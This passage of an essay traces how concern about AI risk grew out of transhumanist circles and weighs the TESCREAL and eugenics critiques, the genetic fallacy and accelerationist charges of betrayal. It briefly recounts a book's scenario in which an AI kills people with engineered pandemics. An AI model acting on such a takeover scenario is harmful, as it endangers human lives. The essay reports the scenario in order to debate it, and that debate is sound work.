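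Russell's concern is less clearly independent than Wiener's or Good's, because the third edition of his textbook, published in 2009, discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. His example shows that a person can become concerned about AI risk without any interest in life extension, but Yudkowsky may still have influenced him.

People from the transhumanist lists helped concern about AI risk spread through computer science. In 2008 and 2009, the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the long-term future of the field, and most of the panel's members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion. During these years, people from the lists were doing much of the work of turning a few remarks by Wiener and Good into detailed arguments, and later researchers often received the idea in that form.

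The early AI-risk community inherited the idea of Drexler's nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky long expected a superintelligence to use against people. Morris calls it a baseless assumption, and the reviewer at Soft Machines sees almost no progress towards Drexler's version in twenty years. But the case for danger does not rest entirely on nanotechnology, so a mistake about it would not discredit the whole case. According to Watkins, the central story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is about an AI that reduces the human population with a series of engineered pandemics. A reader who rejects the nanotechnology still has to ask whether a much more capable machine could find some other way to kill people.

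### The link to eugenics

Some of the evidence of links to eugenics is solid. Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians list in 1996. He apologised for it in 2023 and said it did not represent his views, but Torres objects that he never withdrew its claim about race and intelligence. In his early work on existential risk, Bostrom also listed the possibility that humanity would gradually become less intelligent because less intellectually gifted people would have more children.

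Torres also cites a report by the news site Vox that leaders of the effective altruism movement tested a system for scoring members. The system deducted points for an IQ below 120 and added points for working on subjects like AI safety.

Such facts are relevant to anyone deciding whether to join or fund these groups, but much less relevant to whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Eugenicists treated intelligence as a mark of human worth, whereas the argument for AI risk depends on the claim that great intelligence does not bring good values with it. Yudkowsky began to fear superintelligence only when he stopped assuming that it would be moral. Even Morris, who admires the paper, finds its link between eugenics and AI underexplored and "maybe strained".

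### The machine-learning researchers arrive

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. The following January, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research. Many AI researchers signed the letter. Jaan Tallinn, a large donor to MIRI, had co-founded the institute, so the old network helped bring the newcomers in.

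In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed such problems as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when its instructions don't mention vases. Olah had spoken as a Thiel Fellow at the last Singularity Summit run by the Singularity Institute, but engineers could study the robot problem without knowing about that connection or taking anyone's word that the problem was real.

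Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early research on neural networks, began warning publicly about AI in 2023. He said he had previously thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but that recent progress had changed his mind. Critics can evaluate that reason without examining his social ties.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) applies the TESCREAL account to today's AI safety field, arguing that it neglects harm to Black people because of its intellectual roots. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share of each year's papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. By their totals, the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,290.

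| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harms that affect society directly | 11% | 78% |

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it a central subject. Silva and Oduro also point out that most AI companies' safety frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions.

The contrast between the two kinds of research comes partly from the definitions. The models had to put each paper in exactly one class. Silva and Oduro defined ethics to include discrimination, and safety to include misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics, however much its authors cared about safety. The count of eight is still surprisingly low, because a safety paper could easily discuss race as a secondary topic.

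The figures show what the field studies but not why. An ordinary division of labour between two research communities could produce much the same numbers, and so could funders who prefer one set of problems. Silva and Oduro take the link to eugenics from Gebru and Torres and do not test it.

The critics' complaint about neglect can be valid without their argument from shared history. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes the concept of AI safety from people's particular conceptions of it, much as people who value justice may disagree about what is just. The ideas that critics call TESCREAL belong to one conception, which includes a particular view of AGI's place in human history. Someone who rejects that view can still want safe AI and argue that safety should include protection from racism.

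### When does the origin of an argument matter?

Judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it is called the genetic fallacy. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* rejects such reasoning in its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arguing that if they say everyone will die, the only question that matters is whether they are right. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology but notes that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

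An argument's origins do matter to people who can't check it themselves, which is nearly everyone. They have to decide whom to trust, so it is sensible for them to ask about a speaker's past forecasts and personal stake, and how many of the people who agree reached their view separately. If a hundred LessWrong readers learned the argument from the same posts, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of a hundred people who reached it independently. Hinton's agreement adds more than theirs, though less than it would if nobody had made the argument before him.

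A personal stake can also make a warning more credible. Someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing has a strong motive to believe it will be safe. If that person concludes it would kill everyone and asks for a ban, they are giving up something they badly want.

Strange motives can also lead to real results. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a favourable review of Becker, compares the pursuit of AGI to the alchemists' search for eternal life. But he also recalls the sociologist Max Weber's theory that Calvinists' fear of damnation helped produce the savings that got modern capitalism going. The resulting economy was real even if their fear was unfounded, and Farrell thinks the quest for eternal life may similarly have helped bring about today's AI models.

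A critic does better to attack the argument directly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, did so in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025). They targeted Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they could find no standard argument that unites the AI-safety community. If they are right, discrediting Yudkowsky would not discredit Russell's or Hinton's arguments.

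### The charge of betrayal

People who want faster AI make almost the opposite accusation, that AI-safety advocates deserted the cause. Thiel comes closest to saying so outright, complaining that they went from transhumanism to opposing technology. Andreessen supplied the moral argument behind this accusation in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that slowing AI causes deaths it could have prevented, and that these deaths are a form of murder. The young Yudkowsky had reasoned in much the same way, and so does Max More in his case against a pause.

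The transhumanist movement never committed itself to ending death as soon as possible whatever the risk, so campaigning to ban superintelligence need not mean deserting it. More himself had worried about superintelligent machines in 1996, and the Transhumanist Declaration gives priority to reducing existential risks as well as to preserving life. Transhumanists could change their minds about how dangerous AI was without abandoning either aim.

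Gebru and Torres accuse AI-safety advocates of being too faithful to transhumanism, and Thiel accuses them of not being faithful enough. Both accusations could be partly true, because people can keep some of a movement's hopes and reject its usual means. But together they make it very hard to judge who is right about AI by how closely they follow transhumanism. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) notes that longtermism can likewise support either warnings about existential risk or the pursuit of AGI. Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence built soon would kill everyone, and Andreessen believes that it would not. If sharing these ideas discredits one belief, it discredits the other equally, even though one of them has to be closer to the truth.

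Torres accepts that the two camps differ mainly in the probabilities they assign, and only evidence about AI systems can settle that disagreement. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Torres is one of the fiercest critics of these movements, but this policy is close to what Yudkowsky wants from governments.
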